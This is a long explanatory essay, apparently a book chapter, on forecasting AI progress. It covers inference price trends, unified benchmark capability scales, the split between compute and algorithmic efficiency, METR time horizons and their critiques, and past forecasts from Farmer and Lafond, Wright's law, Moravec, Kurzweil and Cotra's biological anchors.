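The estimates so far follow the cheapest or best models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tried to measure prices across the whole market, using 21,024 posted prices and a capability score estimated from many benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a typical existing model fell by only 7% a year. But new models often cost about the same as the weaker ones they replace, so following existing models misses most of the improvement. Zhu's main index, which estimates the price per token at constant capability, fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%).

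A 40% fall in price is a factor of 1.7, far below 13. Part of the difference arises because Zhu's index averages over all models, but even among models above the 75th percentile of capability in January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by a factor of only 2.3 a year. The studies also cover different years and use different levels of performance.

Zhu's result depends heavily on the period measured. Two months in 2025, when several cheap and capable models entered the market, account for half the total decline, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Starting the period one month later reduces the estimated yearly fall from 40% to 35%. Leaving out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data reduces it to 29%, and the interval around that estimate includes zero. Zhu concludes that the rate does not support a forecast.

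In August 2026, the first version of *The Price of Intelligence* also claimed that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use was growing faster than token prices were falling. Zhu has since withdrawn this claim. The revised estimates, all ending in July 2026, differ on whether the price per task rose or fell.

| Start of series | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
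|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The three series also use somewhat different statistical methods, but the main problem is the token counts. Artificial Analysis measured them only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to assume that each model had used the same number of tokens in earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to confirm or refute the 13x estimate.

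Posted prices may differ from what customers pay. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, according to the payments company Ramp, American businesses were paying an average of 68 cents per million tokens, down 41% from $1.15 in March. The share of their usage going to frontier models also fell, from 53% in early August to 45% by September, so part of the fall in the average price may come from businesses switching to cheaper models.

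Cheaper tokens have not reduced total spending either. In June, Fortune reported that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025.

### What cheaper use means for training

A developer can make a model cheaper to use by spending more on its training. According to DeepMind's formula, the model in the earlier example, with 5.8 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens of training text, has the same loss as one a quarter of its size trained on about 11 times as much text. The smaller model needs roughly a quarter of the computation to produce each token, but nearly three times as much to train. The price of using a model at this level of performance could therefore fall fourfold even as training became less efficient.

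Other savings apply only after training. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* attributes part of the price fall to quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. Quantising a finished model does not reduce the computation used to train it.

Cheaper inference helps developers who use models to produce training data. A million answers to GPQA-style questions would have cost $300,000 at o3's price and $400 at Luna's. Developers save on synthetic data if those answers are good enough to teach another model, though they pay their own running costs rather than these prices.

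Reinforcement learning also requires a model to make huge numbers of attempts, but a developer trying to extend the frontier needs its newest model to attempt difficult problems. Gundlach and colleagues think the cost of this training probably follows the rising cost of running frontier models on benchmarks. As the Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out, the total cost of training the leading models keeps rising even as a given level of ability gets cheaper.

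These prices can help forecast how soon an existing ability will become cheap, but not when a model will first reach a new level of performance. METR notes in a July 2026 discussion of ability measures that the cost of reaching a score is finite only if the model can reach it at all.

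## From more effective computation to more capable systems

Most people who read a forecast of effective compute want to know what AI systems will be able to do. A scaling law can be used to estimate a model's prediction error from its effective compute, but nobody has a reliable formula for working out from that error which tasks the model can do. Forecasters therefore measure ability directly, and either extend the trend in those measurements or try to link them to compute.

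### From prediction error to tasks

A language model's loss is its average error over all the word fragments it predicts, so a developer who sees the loss fall can't tell from that number alone whether the model has improved at spelling, recalling names or working through a proof.

Small improvements can also matter a lot in long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. On the same assumption, a model with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task, and halving the error rate raises that to 138 steps.

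With an exponent of 0.05 and effective compute growing 15x a year, the removable loss falls by about 13% a year. If the error rate per step fell only that fast, the tasks that models can complete would lengthen by about 15% a year. But the length of the software tasks they can complete has grown several-fold a year. Models must be improving far faster at the steps that matter for these tasks, or at repairing their own mistakes, than at predicting text in general, and a scaling law for loss does not show how much faster.

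Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but each benchmark covers only the few years before models reach the top of it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of a forecaster in 2013, who might have extrapolated speech-recognition scores to 2015 but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

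### One scale for many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and four colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published in December 2025, joins many benchmarks into a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model with C equal to D scores 50%. Ho's team fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so the team set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, to 0 and its α to 1.

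On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The equation predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, and would predict 1.5% and 50% on a test with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 4. The same difference in capability therefore produces a gap of 10 percentage points on one test and nearly 50 on the other, so the growth of a single score is a poor measure of the pace of progress.

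The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rise was nearly linear, although the fit uses neither release dates nor compute. Dropping benchmarks at random hardly changed the slope.

A single capability score can't describe every ability. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. Ho's team also checked whether developers had tuned their models to popular tests, by comparing benchmarks whose results developers publish with benchmarks they ignore. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, a difference that equals two or three months of progress and could be due to chance.

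Epoch AI applies the same method to continually updated data, with different units, and publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Splitting progress between compute and methods

To connect capability with training compute, Ho's team used the equation

C = k ln F + b.

F is the training compute in FLOP, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant k measures how much capability rises when a developer uses more compute with the same methods and data, and b measures the quality of those methods and data. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of compute adds the same amount to capability.

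The team estimated k from families of models that share one recipe and differ mainly in size. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Subtracting k ln F from the capability of each leading model gives its b, which rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could use this rise to reach the same capability with less compute, by a factor of

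e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

This lies between the usual 3x and Ho's later best guess of 10x, but the estimates range from 1x to 50x across the three families.

The equation also shows where the growth in capability came from. If training compute grows 5x a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units a year. Better methods and data add another 0.30, for a total of 0.57, close to the observed 0.55.

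The agreement means little, because b is what remains of a model's capability after subtracting the contribution of compute, and adding the two back together must give roughly the original number. Only the 5x comes from elsewhere, so the agreement is evidence of little more than that compute in this sample grew at about the usual rate. Repeating the calculation for each family makes the problem clear.

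| Family used to estimate k | k | From 5x more compute | From methods and data | Total per year | Implied efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 5x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 4x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 20x |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 6x |

All four rows match the observed growth about equally well, although their efficiency gains vary fivefold. Ho's team is more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

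Other choices also change the estimate. Tracking the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable ones, gives 9x a year. Estimating k from all models together gives only 2.7x a year for the most capable models. Ho's team considers that figure too low because newer models have both more compute and better methods, so pooling all models attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

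The equation also assumes that better methods raise b and don't change k. An invention like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, would raise k instead. Ho's team did not have enough data to test this.

### The faster pace since 2024

Capability rose by an average of 0.55 units a year, but growth sped up. When Ho's team allowed the trend line to bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, almost twice as fast.

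If compute grew 5x a year throughout, it contributed 0.27 units to each figure. That leaves 0.08 units a year for methods and data before the bend and 0.42 after it, equivalent to efficiency gains of about 1.6x and 12x a year. Both estimates depend on k, which is uncertain, but they show how much the average of 6x depends on the years it covers.

Much of the change probably came from reasoning models. Every model in the data that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Ho and Arden Berg estimated a one-time gain of roughly 10x for early reasoning models, which corresponds to 0.39 units with k at 0.168. The faster slope added about 0.45 units between April 2024 and the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, so reasoning could explain most of that addition.

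But the pace had picked up before reasoning models arrived. Among the well-known models the paper lists, the best capability rose only from 1.60 to 1.67 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus a year later. It then reached 1.81 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 1.97 with its October update, neither of which was a reasoning model. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore be a recovery from a slow year.

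Ho's team also extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 to test how well it would have predicted the following year. The forecast would have been slightly too low. Using the slope from before April 2024, 0.352 units a year, would have given a worse forecast. Continuing at that rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.81 gives 2.22 for August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 2.65.

The team also simulated detecting such a change as it happens. Its method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no change. The 2024 acceleration would not have triggered the alarm, because the pace rose 1.95-fold, below the team's threshold of 2.

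### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures capability in a more familiar unit, the time a person needs for a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates this. METR pays experts to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates each task's length from their successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

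A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much sooner. A model with that horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first version of the measure. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

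*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 revision, gives about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025. Dror Poleg reports METR's fitted values from a results file that runs to April 2026. METR updated the measure again in November, and the doubling time is now 3.6 months, according to The Information as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

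| Source | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3x |
| Poleg, from METR's file | whole series to April 2026 | 188 days | 3.8x |
| Poleg, from METR's file | since 2023 | 129 days | 7.1x |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 2024–2025 | 3.5 months | 11x |
| Faisal, on METR's November update | recent models | 3.6 months | 10x |

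The same report puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, as it did originally, it would grow from 40 hours to about 11 weeks of work in two more years, or to about two years of work if it doubled every 3.6 months.

Ho's team found that capability on their scale predicts METR's horizons well. Their fitted conversion is

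horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58),

so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to 0.19 units of capability, and growth of 0.55 units a year means a doubling about every four months. Extending that growth gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. The paper converts this into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be weeks of 168 hours, since the formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4, or nearly a year of ordinary working weeks.

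The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar link to METR's measure. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's November 2026 critique, five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. A doubling every four months would therefore match a rise of about 15 points a year.

### When models outgrow the tasks

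*How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, compares METR's chart with Moore's law. But engineers can count the transistors on a chip, whereas METR has to infer a model's time horizon from a sample of tasks, which has to include some that the model fails.

By early 2026, few such tasks were still hard enough to test the best models. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, going from the low end of that interval to the high end would take more than a year. Because of this uncertainty, Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

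The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of more than eight hours, and relied on estimates for the others. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so older published values are not strictly comparable with newer ones. Two months later it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

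*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's curve-fitting almost guarantees that the trend will continue, because a new model that solves just one more task will move the time horizon up the expected line. This is a serious problem at the top of the range, where there are few tasks. But the curve-fitting cannot explain the rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to several hours for later models, which had to solve many more tasks.

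Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR tested a small and unrepresentative group of people. If they were all five times slower than specialists, every horizon would be five times too long. With a four-month doubling time, forecasts of when models reach a given horizon would then be about nine months too early, but the doubling time would be unchanged. The bias would distort the trend only if it differed between short and long tasks.

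METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones. Longer tasks let METR measure more capable systems, but they also make it rely more on estimates of how long people would take, since few people can spend weeks on a test.

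### Checkable tasks and real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the results. Witkin points out that they also involve no other people or AI agents and rarely penalize mistakes. Developers can train models on similar tasks by reinforcement learning, because the score can serve as the reward. Progress may therefore be fastest on the work that is easiest to measure.

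The November update gives this some support. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result shows how fast models are improving at such work, because measuring that would require comparable tests of older models.

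OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at real research tasks. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

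Agents at OpenAI thus succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly two or three hours, compared with about 40 hours in METR's suite. Naam finds an even wider gap at 80% reliability. He estimates that agents succeed that often on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons he derives from the models' capability scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

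Some of this gap comes from comparing different people. METR's experts had never seen the project, while an OpenAI researcher estimates the time for someone who knows it well. By one estimate that Naam cites, familiarity could account for up to 10x, which would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

Naam also argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Progress on longer tasks looks better. In October, agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length they could handle at that lower level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. Agents may be getting better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, but seven months of one company's estimates are not enough to establish a trend in either.

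### Extending outputs or adding up inputs

Extrapolating a measure of capability requires fewer assumptions than forecasting from spending, chips and algorithms. A forecaster who extends the trend of 0.55 units a year doesn't need to know k, and the uncertainty over whether efficiency gains are closer to 4x or 20x has almost no effect on the forecast. The trend also includes improvements that aren't counted in statistics on training compute, such as better post-training and longer reasoning.

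However, the line cannot show what would happen if one of the inputs changed. Suppose that growth in training compute slowed from 5x to 2x a year while methods and data kept improving as before. With the average k, capability would grow by 0.41 units a year instead of 0.57, a slowdown of 27%. The slowdown would be 31% with LLaMA 2's k and 19% with LLaMA 3.1's. The split between compute and methods therefore matters to a forecaster who expects compute growth to change. The slowdown would be larger if researchers need growing amounts of compute to find better methods.

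Knowing the inputs also helps us judge whether a recent change of pace will last. If reinforcement learning used 1% of a developer's compute and its share grew fivefold each year, it would take up the whole budget in less than three years. After that, it could grow no faster than the budget. If the rapid growth in horizons since 2024 depends on reinforcement learning's rising share of compute, it should slow as that share becomes large.

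There is no clear sign of a slowdown so far. A doubling every 3.6 months corresponds to 0.63 units a year under the conversion that Ho's team fitted, close to the 0.689 they measured after April 2024. If reasoning had brought a one-time gain and nothing had followed it, growth should have fallen back by now.

Progress at Anthropic may even have sped up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and reported in November 2026 that its capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that part of the evidence comes from three unreleased models that outperform any the public has seen. The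 commentator Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

The index doesn't show why the pace changed. METR is confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. A forecaster who extends the steeper line assumes that whatever caused it will continue.

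For forecasts a year or two ahead, a measured trend in capability is usually the better starting point, because it avoids multiplying several uncertain rates. Over longer periods, growth in inputs matters more, since spending and compute can reach limits that capability scores would not reveal in advance. More data from developers could connect the two methods. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI recently published how the perplexity of its pre-trained models, a measure of prediction error, has improved over time, and proposed using it to track the pace of progress. If other developers did the same and disclosed their training compute, researchers could estimate the efficiency of leading models without relying on benchmark scores or on three families of LLaMA.

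## How well extrapolated trends have predicted

Forecasters can test an extrapolation method on past data. For example, they can predict the price of a technology in 2000 using only data available in 1990, then compare the prediction with the actual price. Researchers have done this for dozens of technologies, so we know roughly how fast the errors grow. Forecasts of AI are harder to score because most combine several trends and then assume how much computation a given ability will require.

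### Random walks with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple rule on 53 technologies, ranging from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer. They treated the cost of each one as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average change per year, and n(t) is a random shock that makes one year better or worse than average. The model assumes that shocks have lasting effects, so after a bad year the cost changes at its usual pace from its new level and doesn't return to the old trend line. An industry that plans around a target, as chip makers did with Moore's law, may try to catch up, but most technologies have no such target.

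To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond started from the latest cost and added the average yearly change over the past m years. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the record, so one unusual year at either end can shift the whole forecast. If s is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the variance of the error t years ahead is

s² × (t + t²/m).

The first term comes from the t new shocks before the forecast date, and the second from misjudging the average pace. With m observations, the estimated pace has a variance of s²/m, and the same error recurs in every year of the forecast, which multiplies this variance by t². The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. In longer forecasts, misjudging the pace causes most of the error.

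Suppose that algorithmic efficiency has grown by 3x a year on average and that s is 0.5, so a typical year brings a gain between 1.8x and 4.9x. The central forecast is a gain of about 59,000x over ten years. With ten years of data, one standard deviation is a factor of about 9, so the gain has roughly a two-in-three chance of being between 6,300x and 550,000x. Thirty years of data would reduce that factor to about 6.

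| Years ahead | 10 years of data | 30 years of data | 10 years of data, shocks partly carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7x | 1.7x | 1.7x |
| 5 | 3.9x | 3.3x | 5.9x |
| 10 | 9x | 6x | 20x |
| 20 | 48x | 18x | 180x |

If efficiency improves 3x a year, a factor of 9 is two years of progress. A forecaster whose estimate of efficiency in ten years' time is off by that factor could therefore still predict to within about two years when efficiency will reach a given level.

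In their main test, Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only the five latest yearly changes and made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Years of unusually fast or slow progress tended to follow years of the same kind. A model in which part of each shock carries over into the next year matched the errors well, and the last column of the table applies it to the same example.

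The example may still understate the uncertainty of AI forecasts, because the technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. The two curves Farmer and Lafond fitted to this relationship imply an s of 0.54 or 0.86 for a technology that improves 3x a year. Neither curve is reliable at that speed, since the fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved only 2.3x a year. With ten years of data and an s of 0.86, a ten-year forecast would have a standard deviation of more than 40x, even if shocks don't carry over. Transistor prices fell much more steadily, by 39% a year with an s of 0.24, so a ten-year forecast based on the full record would have a standard deviation of only about 2.4x.

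One of their forecasts can now be tested. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, which implies about $0.30 in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the 2023 cost at $0.26, in 2020 rather than 2013 dollars. This is very accurate for a ten-year forecast, though solar panels were already a well-known success when Farmer and Lafond made it.

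### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that μ never changes. Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks in the trend, but their data contain several clear ones, so their hindcast errors include the effect of ordinary breaks. They concluded that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. A forecaster with ten years of data on one technology cannot tell whether the next break will be ordinary.

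They also left out 13 of their original 66 technologies because these had not clearly improved. One was nuclear power, which became more expensive. They judged this from each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had, so the hindcasts cover only technologies that turned out to keep improving. Even these tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years.

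A more important omission for AI is that the formula treats past values as known. That is nearly true of prices, but researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from a fitted equation. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for language models, 1.8x to 6.3x a year, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.32 in the yearly logarithmic rate. Over ten years, one standard deviation compounds to a factor of about 24, more than the entire error in the example with ten years of data. More years of data will not remove this uncertainty if the equation itself is biased, as Whitfill suspects.

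The usual alternative to extrapolation is expert judgement, which has also failed. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. An extrapolation can be just as wrong, but its method is explicit, so others can measure how often it fails.

### Wright's law

A trend over time gives a forecast without explaining why the technology improves. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the manufacture of aeroplanes, proposed a rule based on production instead. Wright's law holds that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. As an equation,

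cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w),

where B and w are constants for each technology. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn from experience.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six rules by using each to predict the past costs of 62 technologies from earlier data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law, which researchers in this field often use to mean that the cost of any technology falls exponentially with time, did almost as well. A rule that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the main comparison. When records are short, an extra constant is more likely to fit chance variation in past data than to improve the forecast.

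The two best rules perform alike because production has usually grown exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a continuous rate g and costs fall at a rate r, then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −w, where w = r/g, and both rules make the same forecast. For example, if production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, both rules predict that costs will fall by 20% every three years. Their forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes.

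| Production now doubles every | Yearly fall in cost, Wright's law | Yearly fall in cost, time trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 14% | 7% |
| 3 years | 7% | 7% |
| 6 years | 4% | 7% |

Nagy and colleagues could not tell which rule would be right in the first and last rows, because their data contained too few cases in which production did not grow exponentially. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached a similar result with 51 products and technologies. They also point out that tests of Wright's law usually assume the forecaster knows future production. A real forecaster has to predict it, which adds error.

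Even a perfect fit would not prove that production lowers costs. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, so falling costs may instead increase production, and Lafond and colleagues cite research in which technologies improved substantially before anyone had produced much. The difference matters for policy because a government can speed up progress by buying more of a product if experience lowers costs, but can wait if costs fall with time regardless of production.

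Forecasts based on time and on production can differ, as they do for solar power. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050 if the past trend over time continues. But production cannot keep growing at its current rate, because solar and wind would then supply all useful energy by around 2036. With plausible slower growth, Wright's law gives $12 to $15. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider this difference small compared with the other uncertainties and say the best method remains an open question.

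AI spending has also grown at a rate that cannot continue indefinitely. If algorithms improve because developers spend more on research and computation, a forecast based on time will be too high once spending growth slows, and too low if it speeds up. Nobody has a long record of algorithmic progress during a slowdown in investment, so researchers cannot use the AI data to tell which of the two rules predicts better either.

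Baumgärtner and Farmer also found that forecasting the parts of a cost separately can change the overall forecast. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. Because the total is the sum of these costs, wind electricity should approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour however cheap turbines become. Effective compute has no such floor or ceiling, because its factors multiply. If chips stopped improving, higher spending and better algorithms would still increase it, but more slowly.

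### Moravec and Kurzweil

Some of the best-known early forecasts of AI extended hardware trends to the point where a cheap computer would match the human brain. In his 1998 article *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and he expected machines that fast to be cheap in the 2020s. This was a good forecast of hardware. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and cost $26,000 in 2025, or about $2,600 per 10¹⁴ operations a second.

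In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2020. At the H100's 2025 price, $1,000 bought about 4 × 10¹³, some 260 times less. Shorter number formats would narrow the gap but not close it. Kurzweil had assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking. He had some evidence for this, since Nagy and colleagues mention research showing that information technology had improved faster than exponentially over long periods. But an acceleration is harder to extrapolate than a steady rate, because a small error in it compounds first in the growth rate and then in the forecast. If calculations per dollar doubled every two years, they would reach Kurzweil's figure about twenty years late.

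The inference from hardware to ability was weak in both forecasts. An estimate of the brain's speed indicates how much computing power a machine might need to run a mind, but a machine also needs computing power to learn its abilities. A single H100 is ten times faster than Moravec's estimate for the brain, yet it would need thousands of years to train a leading model.

### Cotra's biological anchors

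In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a model of when a developer would be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She based her estimates of the computation required, called biological anchors, on quantities such as the brain's computing power, the computation a brain performs in a lifetime, and all the computation nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She then forecast spending, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when effective compute would reach each anchor. Her median date was 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later.

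In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concludes that Cotra's model was close on spending and the price of computation but far underestimated algorithmic progress. His comparison uses a report card that John Crox published in 2025 on Tom Davidson's later version of the model.

| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Crox, from Epoch AI's figures |
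|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8x (implied by the other two) | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

Over five years, effective compute would grow about 600-fold at the forecast rate and 140,000-fold at the later one. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale. Crox based the later column partly on projections of what companies plan to do. Epoch AI now reports that training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020. At that rate, effective compute would grow 15x a year, and Cotra's forecast of compute would look less accurate than Alexander suggests.

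Cotra acknowledged that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition, or 1.7x a year. She lengthened this halving time because she expected slower progress on a broad ability than on a narrow test that many researchers were trying to improve on. A gain of 1.3x a year corresponds to a halving time of about 32 months, twice as long as in her source.

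Alexander blames the error on AlexNet being an easy target. That can only be part of the reason, because Erdil and Besiroglu later found fast progress even near AlexNet's accuracy. Cotra's adjustment from 1.7x to 1.3x accounts for almost a third of the gap between 1.3x and 3x. The rest comes from relying on a series that showed slower progress than language models made. The size of the error is unknown, because 3x is only one estimate. Cotra was much further off if Ho's best guess of 10x a year is right, but the error is modest if algorithms improved by 2x a year.

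The writer known as Nostalgebraist had criticised the model early enough to matter. He argued that a seemingly elaborate forecast could depend on one or two numbers, and noted that Cotra had based her algorithmic forecast on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the halving time of compute prices, instead of ranges that could change over time. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast. A forecaster who had allowed algorithms to improve by anything from 1.3x to 3x a year would have considered much earlier dates likely.

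Cotra's estimates of how much computation is enough are much harder to check. The middle anchor is about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP with the methods of 2020, about eleven orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used. Effective compute would grow that much in about 20 years at 3.6x a year, or 11 years at 10.7x. When Crox put the newer rates into Davidson's model, the predicted date moved to 2030. Alexander takes this as evidence that the method was sound, because many people now expect similar dates. But that date has not yet arrived, and those people may be extending the same trends.

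Alexander offers a partial test of the brain anchor. Its lowest versions assume that a model only has to learn tasks lasting a few seconds to transform the world. He rules those out because models can now do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without having done so. He also thinks versions that require tasks lasting years are unlikely to be right, because most long projects consist of shorter tasks. The remaining versions are close to the forecasting model's average, so removing the extremes hardly changes the dates it predicts.

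People also disagree about whether training compute explains recent progress. In the discussion of *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, one participant argues that AI has sped up because models now compute for longer before they answer, and that GPT-5 is probably no more than about ten times bigger than GPT-4. Cotra's model has no separate term for the computation models do when they are used. If that computation accounts for much of the progress since 2024, a correct forecast of effective training compute would still have missed part of the cause.

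### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests). Some questions covered the inputs to Cotra's model, so Rose Hadshar and the institute could use the tournament's answers as inputs.

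With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 35% chance that developers could afford enough computation for transformative AI by 2070, and 60% by 2100. Cotra's own inputs had given about 46% by 2050. The superforecasters therefore expected considerably slower trends than she did.

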